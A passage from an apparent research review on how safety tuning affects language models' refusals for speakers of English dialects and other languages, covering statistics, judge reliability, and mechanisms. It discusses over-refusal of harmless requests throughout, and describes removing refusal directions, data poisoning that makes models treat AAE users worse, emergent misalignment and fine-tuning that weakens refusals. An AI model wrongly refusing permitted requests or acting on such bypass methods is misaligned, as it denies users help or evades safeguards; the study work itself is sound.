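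McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether such a gap could be due to chance. It ignores the 940 pairs with the same decision in both versions, because they contain no information about which variety the model refuses more often. If wording made no difference, the other 60 pairs should split about evenly between the two kinds of flip. With b pairs refused only in AAE and c refused only in SAE, the statistic is

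(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400/60 ≈ 6.7

An imbalance this large would occur by chance about once in a hundred tests (p ≈ 0.01). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the model probably refuses requests in AAE more often, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Much of the test's power comes from the pairing. If the researcher had sent 1,000 AAE requests and 1,000 unrelated SAE requests and found the same rates of 7% and 5%, the p-value would be about 0.06. Power also depends on sample size. With 500 pairs and half as many flips of each kind, the statistic falls to 3.3 and p rises to about 0.07.

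If the 60 flips had split 30 and 30, the refusal gap and McNemar's statistic would both be zero, and the model would look fair in a report that gave only averages. Yet 60 people in 1,000 would still get a different decision if they worded the same request in the other variety, including 30 AAE users who could have gotten an answer by writing in SAE.

To find the effect of safety tuning, the researcher has to repeat the test on the copy trained without safety examples. If that copy refuses 12 requests only in AAE and 7 only in SAE, its gap is 0.5 points. Safety tuning then accounts for 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, which is most of the safety-tuned model's dialect gap.

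### How scoring can mislead

All of these measures depend on telling refusals from answers. With thousands of replies to classify, most studies use a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Both methods make mistakes, which can differ between varieties of English.

Haq and Saldías counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "please provide". They checked 504 replies by hand and found that the list had not flagged any that did what the user asked. But of the 1,743 replies they counted as refusals, only 38 explicitly refused on policy grounds. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. Each prompt was the beginning of a sentence from Wikipedia, so the evasions may just have been responses to a message that looked incomplete. They fail the user whatever their cause, but they are poor evidence about the effect of safety tuning.

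A phrase list can also miss real refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 15 differently worded refusals, one of which, "That's not something I can provide guidance on", contains none of the phrases on Haq and Saldías's list. If a model refuses more casually when the user writes casually, the list will undercount refusals of prompts written in dialect.

Language models used as judges cope better with varied wording but often disagree. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku to sort 35,005 replies to harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. The two models gave the same label to 89.1% of the replies, but much of that agreement was on obvious refusals. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. Llama labelled 1,955 replies as full compliance and Claude labelled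 2,915, but only 1,417 replies received that label from both. The harmful-compliance rate would thus be 5.6% using Llama's labels and 8.3% using Claude's.

The requests in Larsen's study were ordinary benchmark prompts, and a judge may do worse when it reads dialect. Lucas and colleagues asked six general-purpose models to identify disinformation without training them for the task. The most accurate, Mistral 7B, scored 11 points lower on dialect than on SAE, and some models gave no verdict on up to 98% of the dialect texts. Spotting a refusal is easier than spotting disinformation, so judges of refusals probably make fewer errors, but even a very small number can matter. If a judge wrongly labelled 3% of the AAE replies as refusals but only 1% of the SAE ones, those errors alone would create a gap of 2 points.

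When prompts are parallel, researchers can show the judge the SAE version of the request alongside every reply, since both versions ask for the same thing. The judge then never has to interpret the dialect prompt, though it might still misread a reply written in dialect.

Confused replies can look like safe ones, and this problem is harder to fix. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a preliminary report from 2026, describes a volunteer team's tests of Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. The team wrote harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian, the way bilingual people often mix languages. Some replies were in the wrong language, some treated the prompt as text to translate, and others made no sense. The team put these replies in a separate category, "confused".

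Before the team fine-tuned it, Tiny Aya would have been rated 96% safe on a simple safe-or-unsafe score, even though it refused only 66% of the prompts and gave confused replies to about 30%. Cohere Labs does not claim that the confused replies were unsafe. But a later version that understood mixed prompts better would have to either refuse or answer the requests that had drawn those replies, and the 96% score does not predict which it would do.

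In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four versions that they had tuned on safety data in Hausa, a major West African language. All five had a refusal rate of 100% on 500 harmful prompts, but the judge, a Gemini model, rated 96.2% of the original model's supposed refusals as low in quality. When a user asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model rambled about the shop without refusing. Nonsensical replies like this counted as refusals because the judge's instructions allowed it to label any harmless reply as safe.

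The five versions could be distinguished by how often they wrongly refused harmless prompts, but not by their refusal rate on harmful ones. The original model wrongly refused 9.6% of 200 harmless questions. After supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 human-corrected examples, it refused 40.5%, and a further round of DPO lowered this to 11.0%. The DPO version's replies to harmful prompts were again almost all low-quality, so it is unclear how many were real refusals.

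The quality ratings had problems too. *Dahu* is a food made from millet, but when asked what it is, one version replied in fluent Hausa that it was an organisation that looks after animals. The judge rated this answer helpful. Lemofouet and colleagues used this single judge for all the ratings and had no panel of Hausa speakers to check them.

Hausa and mixed English and Hindi are further from a model's training data than most English dialects are. Models still solve most ReDial problems in AAE, so they should produce far less nonsense in response to AAE prompts than to prompts in Hausa or mixed English and Hindi. The Cohere and Hausa results show how a weakness in understanding can look like good safety training, but they don't measure how safety tuning affects a model's handling of dialect. Even Lemofouet and colleagues' comparison starts with a model that had already been instruction-tuned,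 rather than an untuned base model.

An automatic evaluator can also count a confused reply as harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that asked for insults to use against a mother-in-law. One model replied with a vague sentence about the economy. The evaluator recorded this as fulfilling the request, even though a toxicity classifier scored the reply at only 0.04 out of 1. To avoid such errors, researchers need at least four categories of reply: refusal, partial answer, full answer and confused reply.

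### How much scores move by chance

A language model can refuse a request one time and answer it the next. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely word. At higher temperatures the choice is partly random, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained the same way with different seeds will not be identical.

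Fraser and colleagues measured both kinds of randomness. They fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on ordinary instructions with no safety content, running each setup with five seeds. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a standard refusal test, each model fulfilled. After four passes through one of the datasets, a Llama model's score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A researcher who trained one model with a new safety method and one without it could easily mistake this 9-point difference for the method's effect.

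The fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. But the Llama ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a study with a single seed might have found the opposite.

Larsen kept the models fixed and varied only the seed and temperature used to generate answers. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts with five seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, the answers to between 5% and 12% of the prompts received more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 13% to 24%. Labels can change even at temperature 0 because small rounding differences on graphics processors can change which word is most likely.

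Some of these flips came from the judge, Claude. Qwen 2.5 gave identical replies with all five seeds for 154 prompts, but Claude labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. For Llama 3.1 8B, it labelled one of 643 such sets inconsistently. The flip rate also depends on the number of labels. Across all seeds and temperatures, 24.9% of prompts flipped with three labels, compared with 17.8% when Larsen merged partial answers with compliance and 11.4% when he merged them with refusals.

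These figures suggest that chance could explain the 6% flip rate in the worked example. The numbers are not directly comparable, because Larsen counted a flip if any of five runs differed, which happens more often than a difference between two runs. But a model can produce many flips without reacting to dialect at all. If it refuses 120 of the 1,000 requests half the time, whatever the wording, about 60 pairs will flip. Those flips should divide roughly evenly between the two directions, though, and in the example they split 40 to 20, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

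Researchers can measure this background noise by sending every SAE prompt twice with different seeds and counting how often the decision changes. Only changes between SAE and dialect beyond that number are evidence that wording matters. Running each prompt several times also makes each decision more reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

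### The minimum design

A study that isolates the effect of safety tuning needs two versions of the same base model, both given the same instruction training. One should also be trained on safety examples, and the other on an equal number of ordinary examples, so that both train for the same length of time. Fraser and colleagues found that their ordinary training data made every model fulfil more unsafe requests than before, but the increase was far smaller when they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Any difference in the non-safety data could therefore look like an effect of safety tuning.

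Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot does not isolate the effect of safety tuning, because the two differ in much more than safety examples. *Refuse without Refusal* comes closer by keeping the training settings fixed, changing only the safety responses in the data, and testing each model on both harmful requests and harmless ones that looked harmful. A dialect study could use the same training method and both kinds of request, then add AAE and casual SAE versions of every prompt to separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

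Researchers should train each version with several seeds. Part of the variation between seeds may cancel out, because the same model answers both the SAE and the dialect prompts, and a seed that makes it more lenient overall will raise compliance in both. The variation may not cancel completely, so researchers should also report the range of the change in the dialect gap across seeds.

People who speak the dialect should check the prompts before the test and the automatic labels afterwards, without knowing which model wrote the replies. Reading every pair that flipped takes little time, because there are only 60 in the worked example. They should also read a random sample of the remaining pairs, because a judge that mislabels confusion as refusal in both versions will not record a flip.

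## Why might safety training fail on unfamiliar wording?

Safety training probably fails on unfamiliar wording because its examples cover only a small part of the language a model understands. The model can learn which words tend to appear in harmful requests instead of what makes a request harmful. Learning such a narrow pattern may matter so much because safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply, and its changes inside the model act mainly on inputs that resemble the harmful examples. Most of the evidence comes from languages other than English, artificial data and requests in standard English.

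| Possible cause | Possible effect on dialect users | Tested on English dialects? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples with little linguistic variety | Refusals don't carry over to dialect, or cover too much of it | Partly, on Singlish |
| Reliance on surface words | Innocent phrases trigger refusals, and unfamiliar words hide harm | In harm detectors, but not in chatbots' refusals |
| Refusal concentrated in the opening words | A small shift at the start changes the whole reply | No, inferred from standard English |
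| Small internal changes | The model handles a harmful request as it did before safety training | No, inferred from artificial data and other languages |

### Safety examples cover too little language

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that safety datasets are often much smaller and less varied than pretraining text, and are generally in English. A model can therefore understand a request in a form that none of its safety examples covered. Researchers call this mismatched generalisation. It requires the model to understand the request well enough to answer it, so it differs from plain misunderstanding.

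The clearest evidence comes from other languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, in the same language, answered a general-knowledge question correctly but gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request. On a multilingual set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests in English, 12.5% in Chinese, 40.1% in Bengali and 48.6% in Swahili. Translation can distort a request, so *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, used prompts that people had written directly in each language. In Igala, which is spoken in Nigeria, 55% of the refusal behaviour measured in English disappeared.

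AAE and Singlish share most of their vocabulary with SAE, so safety training should carry over to them far better than to Igala or Swahili. The nearest test on a variety of English is *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), which trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asia, on Singlish forum posts set inside conversational prompts. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's refusal rate on 12,500 unsafe Singlish prompts from 9.3% to 98.5%, and the tuned model wrongly refused only 1.2% of the safe ones.

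However, SEA-Lion's low starting rate doesn't show that safety training in SAE failed to carry over to Singlish, because the model had no explicit safety training to begin with and the study had no matching SAE prompts.

The study is more informative about over-refusal. After supervised fine-tuning, the team trained the model further with KTO, a method that learns from answers marked as good or bad. The model wrongly refused 1.0% of safe prompts when this stage included both safe and unsafe Singlish prompts, and 30.6% when it included only unsafe ones. The model may have come to treat Singlish itself as a reason to refuse, or it may just have refused more of everything. Testing it on harmless SAE prompts would have distinguished the two explanations.

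Safety training can also cover one sign of a person's identity and miss another. Haq and Saldías suggest that this explains an earlier finding that models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named their race, but judged speakers negatively when only their dialect implied it.

### Surface words stand in for intent

With few examples to learn from, a model may rely on words that often appear in harmful requests. A toy classifier shows how this can cause both kinds of error. It starts every message at −1.5, adds 3 if the message contains a form of "kill", and subtracts 2 if it contains "process", a word that its training examples linked to computing. It then converts the score into a probability that the message is harmful:

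p = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

The classifier refuses any message with a probability above 0.5, which means a score above 0.

| Message | Score | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a process" | −1.5 + 3 − 2 = −0.5 | 0.38 | Answered, correctly |
| "We be killing it every show", a harmless boast in AAE | −1.5 + 3 = 1.5 | 0.82 | Refused, wrongly |
| A harmful request in vocabulary that the classifier has never seen | −1.5 | 0.18 | Answered, wrongly |

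Both errors occur because the classifier scores words without considering intent. If the band had written "Our shows always go very well", the score would have been −1.5 and the classifier would have answered. "Killing it" is common in casual SAE too, so this error isn't confined to dialect.

Changing the starting score can't fix both errors. To refuse the harmful request, the classifier would need a starting score above 0, but it would then refuse every message that contains neither word. To answer the boast, it would need a starting score of −3 or lower, but it would then answer every request containing "kill", including real threats. More varied examples would help more. If the classifier learned from them to subtract 2 for "show", the boast would score −0.5 and get an answer.

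*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in real models. GPT-4o rewrote the harmful requests from a safety dataset to remove the harm but keep the rest of the wording. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. A version of Llama 3 whose safety training had been removed refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. It refused 71.4% after fine-tuning on ordinary harmless examples and the original harmful requests paired with refusals.

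The team then reworded the harmless requests in three steps, each further from the original. The refusal rate fell to 45.4% at the last step, which suggests that similarity to the training examples caused the refusals. The rewording also dropped details such as the filing cabinet, so the requests changed in content as well as form.

The choice of harmless examples mattered more than their number. With about 22,000 general examples in the training mix, the model refused 57.2% of the harmless requests in a benchmark called Koala. With only 248 harmless examples built from the wording of the harmful requests, it refused 21.1%, but the share of harmful requests it answered on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Cue words probably don't explain every refusal, because the model trained with the general examples also refused 95.8% of a set of school maths problems, which have little in common with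 requests for help with a crime.

These results lead to two opposite predictions for dialect. A request in dialect may lack the SAE words that trigger a refusal, which would make the model refuse less often. It may also contain a phrase such as "killing it", which would make the model refuse more often. Which effect is larger depends on the prompts and can only be determined by measuring refusal rates.

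Probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal state, also pick up surface patterns. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious from ordinary requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on requests like those in their training data. The team then made malicious requests harmless but kept their structure, for instance by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased a selection of them, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

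A probe is a separate classifier, however, and may rely on an easy clue even if the model has better information. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, provide evidence that models do have better information. They examined the internal states of three chat models at the last word of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, just before the reply. The states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the earlier point, and by whether the model was going to refuse at the later one. Harmless requests that the models refused still looked harmless, on average, at the earlier point.

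Zhao and colleagues also tested cause and effect by shifting the models' internal states. They took harmless requests, such as one about how to "kill the lights", and asked the models whether each could cause harm. The models tended to answer yes after a shift towards "harmful", but still answered no after a shift towards "refuse". This suggests that they have separate scores for harm and refusal, unlike the toy classifier, which has only one score. A chatbot could therefore wrongly refuse an AAE message that it had correctly represented as harmless.

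The direct evidence on English dialects concerns moderation filters. *Not Safe for All* cites earlier work in which these filters penalised minority dialects because of accidental associations between the dialects' surface features and offensive text. Chatbots may learn similar associations, but Xue, Wang, Zhao and their colleagues did not test dialects.

### Refusal depends on the first few words

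A refusal usually opens with a stock phrase, and much of the effect of safety training lies in that opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They took harmful answers and calculated, at each position, how far the two versions disagreed about the next word. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

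D = Σ p(w) × ln( p(w) / q(w) )

Here p(w) is the probability that the aligned model assigns to word w, q(w) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible next words. If the models agree completely, D is 0. D was much higher for the first few words than for later ones.

The opening of a reply also strongly affected the rest of it. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the team made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to provide what was refused.

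Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers don't normally start helping with a harmful request and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so training has little chance to penalise them.

A reply's dependence on its opening explains why a modest change in how often a model starts with a refusal could matter, but not why unfamiliar wording would make a refusal less likely. Suppose a model opens with a refusal for 99% of harmful requests in SAE and 90% in AAE. If the rest of the reply follows from the opening, the model complies with 1% of harmful requests in SAE and 10% in AAE. The same dependence can turn a mistaken "I'm sorry" into a complete refusal of a harmless request.

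Later work suggests that safety training can affect later parts of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared how strongly standard DPO and a version that trains in stages made unsafe text less likely. Between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness inside the model became clearer as a harmful answer went on. Models may therefore still represent harm internally well after ordinary safety training has stopped having much effect on their words. It is not yet known whether training that affects later parts of a reply also narrows safety differences between varieties of English.

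### Small internal changes miss unfamiliar inputs

Safety training may leave most of a model's processing as it was. Jain and colleagues studied this in small models trained on an artificial language, in which they controlled which requests counted as unsafe. They focused on a layer's weights, the numbers by which it transforms its input. If W is the set of weights after instruction training and ΔW is the change from safety training, then for an input a the layer computes

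(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

ΔWa was close to zero for safe inputs, so safety training barely affected them. It was much larger for unsafe inputs like those in the safety data, and it moved them into a separate cluster of inputs that the model learned to refuse.

To imitate unfamiliar wording, the team created commands that were missing from the safety data but did the same things as commands in it. When a model complied with an unsafe request of this kind, the model's internal state for the request resembled that for a safe input. The change that safety training made to the layer's output, ΔWa, was therefore small, and the layer handled the request much as it had before safety training. This analysis covered only requests that got past the safety training, so it explains how failures happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

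Safety training also made the small models less sensitive to tiny changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to tiny changes in safe ones. If the same holds for real language, rewording a harmless request could alter the reply more after safety training than before. This is speculative, because a change of dialect is much larger than the changes tested.

Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3. But there they compared base models with finished chat models, so the differences may partly come from training other than safety training.

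These results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that a model's internal states at the last word of a harmful request still marked it as harmful, even when the model answered it. This may be because Jain and colleagues averaged internal states from the end of the request into the reply, when the decision to answer may already have affected them.

More recent studies have looked for the same weakness across languages. They often describe refusal as a direction, meaning the average difference between a model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reported that a direction from one language also controls refusals in others. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on languages with much less training data. The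 separation score in the table is higher when harmful and harmless requests form more distinct groups inside the model.

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Ivanova then added the English refusal direction to the model's internal state. The share of harmful requests the model did not refuse fell to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) argues that the safety signal is still present in low-resource languages and can be recovered. Ivanova's results suggest this is only partly true for the languages the model represents worst.

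Part of the pattern may reflect the model's poor understanding. Ivanova counted every reply that was not a refusal as compliance, so nonsense in Bashkir would have counted. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of requests, but a separate measure of successful harmful answers was 16%.

These studies don't include equivalent measurements for English dialects. Yang showed that a simple classifier can tell AAE from SAE using a model's internal state, but this doesn't mean that harmful requests in AAE lie closer to harmless ones. Researchers could test this by calculating separation scores for parallel harmful and harmless prompts in both varieties. If they also measured at the two points that Zhao and colleagues used, they could tell whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it but didn't refuse.

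### How fine-tuning can tie behaviour to dialect

Fine-tuning can teach a model to respond to the dialect itself if one kind of reply usually follows AAE in the training data. This could happen by accident if most of the AAE in a safety dataset appeared in harmful requests. The toy classifier might then add 2 for habitual "be". A harmless AAE message with "be" and no alarming words would score 0.5, a probability of 0.62, and the classifier would refuse it. The SAE version would still score −1.5.

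In preliminary experiments posted online in December 2025, a researcher tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A language model converted a small set of SAE prompts into AAE, Qwen answered each version ten times, and GPT-4o rated how well the answers reflected good intentions. GPT-4o rated the original model's answers almost the same in both varieties.

The researcher next tested a copy that other researchers had trained to give bad medical advice. Such training can also cause harmful behaviour on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The training requests were in SAE, and the copy behaved better in AAE on all but a few prompts. Harmful behaviour learned in one variety seemed to carry over only partly to the other, as safety behaviour might.

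In the last experiment, the researcher trained a model on bad advice for AAE requests and sound advice for SAE ones. The model's AAE answers then received lower ratings than its SAE answers on every test prompt, although some of the SAE answers were also bad. These experiments used one model family, a few prompts and an automatic judge. The AAE wording was also more casual than the SAE wording, so informality could explain some of the differences.

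In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) likewise found that corrupted training data made two small Llama models' replies to AAE more toxic, while their replies to SAE changed comparatively little. Both sets of results come from deliberately harmful training. They show that a model can learn to behave worse towards one dialect, but the original Qwen model's near-identical ratings give no sign that its ordinary training had that effect.

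## Does alignment widen the gap between varieties of English?

In tests by Ryan and colleagues, alignment widened the gap between US English and two other varieties, although most of the models improved on all three. Those tests measured alignment as a whole, not safety tuning alone. The studies that come closer to isolating safety tuning compare different languages rather than varieties of English, and in some models English speakers lost the most. Other research has found that aligned chatbots still judge people who write in AAE more harshly than people who write in SAE.

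### A guessing game before and after alignment

Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of a game like Taboo, played by English speakers from the United States, Nigeria and India. One player gives hints about a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. In one US game, the hints included cell phones and a bitten fruit, and the answer was Steve Jobs. The team kept only the games the players had won, cut each transcript off just before the correct guess and asked a model for the secret word. A model's answer counted as correct if it contained the secret word and none of the forbidden ones.

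The team tested nine models with 7 billion parameters each. Two were base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and the other seven were built from them. Of those seven, three had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and four were finished chat models. The team could therefore measure the gap at each stage of training.

The base models Llama 2 and Mistral solved only about 5% and 8% of the games, with a gap of about 1 percentage point between varieties. After alignment, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. The table shows how much supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy, in percentage points, for two models built on Mistral and for Yi, a 6-billion-parameter model that the team tested separately.

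| Fine-tuned model | US English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenChat | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |
| Yi Chat | 4.0 | 2.4 | 7.4 |

Preference tuning had much less effect. It significantly improved Zephyr's score in US English, but Starling's scores did not differ significantly from those of OpenChat, the model it was built on. Most of the widening therefore came from training on example answers, before preference tuning.

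Ryan and colleagues did not count the dialects in the training examples, but their tests in other languages suggest why US English gained most. About 13% of Tülu's fine-tuning examples were in languages other than English, although its developers meant to build an English assistant. Tülu got better at answering questions about a passage in most of the nine languages tested. Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9% English, got significantly worse at the same task in six of the nine. If dialects work the same way, a modest number of examples in Nigerian and Indian English might have narrowed the gap.

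The study also found that a reward model's bias doesn't always carry over to the chat model. Starling's reward model ranked countries much as Americans did in opinion polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll. But the chat model trained with it ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning has little influence on subjects its training prompts don't cover.

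Alignment did change the models' opinions in another test, which used survey questions about politics, religion and other subjects. All the models in the main study agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before alignment, and more with Americans afterward. Because this shift is in what the models say, it could affect Nigerian users even if they write in SAE.

### How much of the widening comes from the test?

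Alignment can widen the gap between varieties of English while still improving the models for Nigerian and Indian users. Adding OpenChat's gains to Mistral's starting score of about 8% gives an accuracy of roughly 44% in US English, 36% in Nigerian English and 28% in Indian English. Indian users would get far more correct answers from OpenChat than from Mistral, but still far fewer than US users would.

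The base models' low scores may also have hidden a gap that already existed. Suppose Mistral understood the games as well as OpenChat did, but gave a usable answer only a fifth of the time because it had not learned to follow instructions. It would then solve about 9% of the US games and 6% of the Indian ones, so a 16-point gap in understanding would look like a 3-point gap. The measured gap was even smaller, about 1 point, so low scores could explain much of the widening but perhaps not all of it.

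The form of an answer can strongly affect test results, as the team found when it tested Qwen 1.5 separately. The chat version seemed to do worse than the base model because it explained each guess first and reached the ten-token limit. With a 100-token limit and the model's usual chat format, alignment improved the results, and the model did best in US English.

Another problem is that the three groups played with different words and gave different hints. In one Indian game, the hints were a bike's accelerator and something people turn on in the dark. If the Indian games happened to be harder, the difference would barely show in a base model that failed at nearly all of them, but it would show once a model could play. To separate the effect of dialect from that of the hints, researchers could have speakers rewrite the Indian and Nigerian games in SAE and test the models on both versions.

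Yi is a partial exception to the pattern. Ryan and colleagues describe its results as similar to the other models' results, but it gained 3.4 points more in Indian English than in US English. It still gained the least in Nigerian English. The variety that benefits most therefore depends on the model and its training data.

None of these results isolates safety tuning. The game contains nothing to refuse, and the models' training combined many kinds of examples.

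### What safety tuning costs in other languages

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to isolate the effect of safety tuning by comparing aligned models with copies that had lost most of their tendency to refuse. They define the safety cost in a language L as the probability that a judge finds the unaligned copy's answer to a harmless request more helpful:

Cost(L) = P(unaligned answer preferred to aligned answer | L)

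Cost(L) is 50% when the aligned model and its unaligned copy are equally helpful on average, and above 50% when the judge prefers the unaligned copy. The extra disadvantage for speakers of L is Cost(L) − Cost(English).

The unaligned copies were four open models whose weights had been edited, without further training, to remove the refusal direction, the internal pattern that leads a model to refuse. Yoon and colleagues took 300 harmless requests, worded so that they might sound dangerous, from three tests of over-refusal and had GPT-4o translate them into five languages. GPT-5 mini then compared each pair of answers in both orders. Its judgments agreed fairly well with those of native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 to 0.66.

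| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in five other languages | Extra cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use other languages consistently lose more than English speakers. Their averages support this only for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. With Qwen3, English speakers lost more.

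The Llama result is hard to interpret because the edit may not have removed enough of the model's safety training. The edited Llama gave unsafe answers to only 30% of harmful English requests, compared with 84% for the edited Gemma. The original and edited Llama may have been too similar for a comparison to show much about the drawbacks of safety tuning.

For both Gemma and Qwen2.5, the judge usually preferred the aligned model to the edited one in every language, but its preference was weaker outside English. Answer length explains part of this difference between English and the other languages. The edited Gemma's answers were typically 29% shorter than the aligned model's in English, but about the same length in the other languages. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the difference fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

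A test with ordinary requests gives better evidence that safety tuning was involved. On 300 instructions that didn't sound dangerous, the extra penalty was 6.2 points for Gemma and −0.1 for Qwen2.5. If the models were weaker in the other languages, or the edit had damaged those languages more, the extra penalty should have been similar for ordinary and dangerous-sounding requests.

Refusals account for only some of the loss. On one of the three tests, the aligned Gemma refused 1% of the requests in English and 5% to 8% in the other languages, but the extra loss was 17 to 26 points. When both versions answered, the preferred answer usually had more practical detail or covered more of the question. A dialect study that counted only refusals would miss this kind of loss.

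The paper's most controlled experiment had a different result. Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of the Qwen3 8B base model on the same 60,000 instructions in six languages. One copy also received 20,000 ordinary instructions in those languages, and the other received 20,000 safety examples in English. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in the four other languages they could test. Among the languages tested, safety training in English therefore made the model less helpful only in English.

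The two copies' extra examples differed in language as well as in safety content. But if the extra English examples affected the safety-trained copy's English, they should have improved it, so this difference probably doesn't explain the result. A bigger limitation is that the experiment used a single small model from the Qwen3 family, whose released 32B model had also shown a larger penalty in English.

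Yoon and colleagues think Qwen3's safety behaviour is less likely to take effect outside English, which would spare users of other languages its drawbacks but leave them less protected. Their safety test only weakly supports this explanation. The released model gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful requests in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages.

The paper leaves dialects such as AAE to future work. Researchers could easily apply its method to AAE by giving an open model and its edited copy the same harmless requests in SAE and AAE, with ordinary requests as a control. The effect would probably differ in size, because AAE is much closer to SAE than Thai or Arabic is to English. Even its direction is uncertain, since it differed between two generations of Qwen.

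### Safety can change after harmless fine-tuning

Developers could try to narrow a dialect gap by fine-tuning a model on text in that dialect. But Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusals. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the language of that data matters. The researchers created 1,000 ordinary questions and answers in English, translated them into eight languages and fine-tuned six small models on each version. They tested the models on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, in English and in the language used for fine-tuning.

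The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that three of the models answered before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Fine-tuning language | Answered in English | Answered in the fine-tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

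After training in Hindi, Llama answered more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi, so testing it in only one language would have given the wrong idea about the other. Qwen's lower figures may just reflect damage from fine-tuning, because the model also answered fewer harmless requests.

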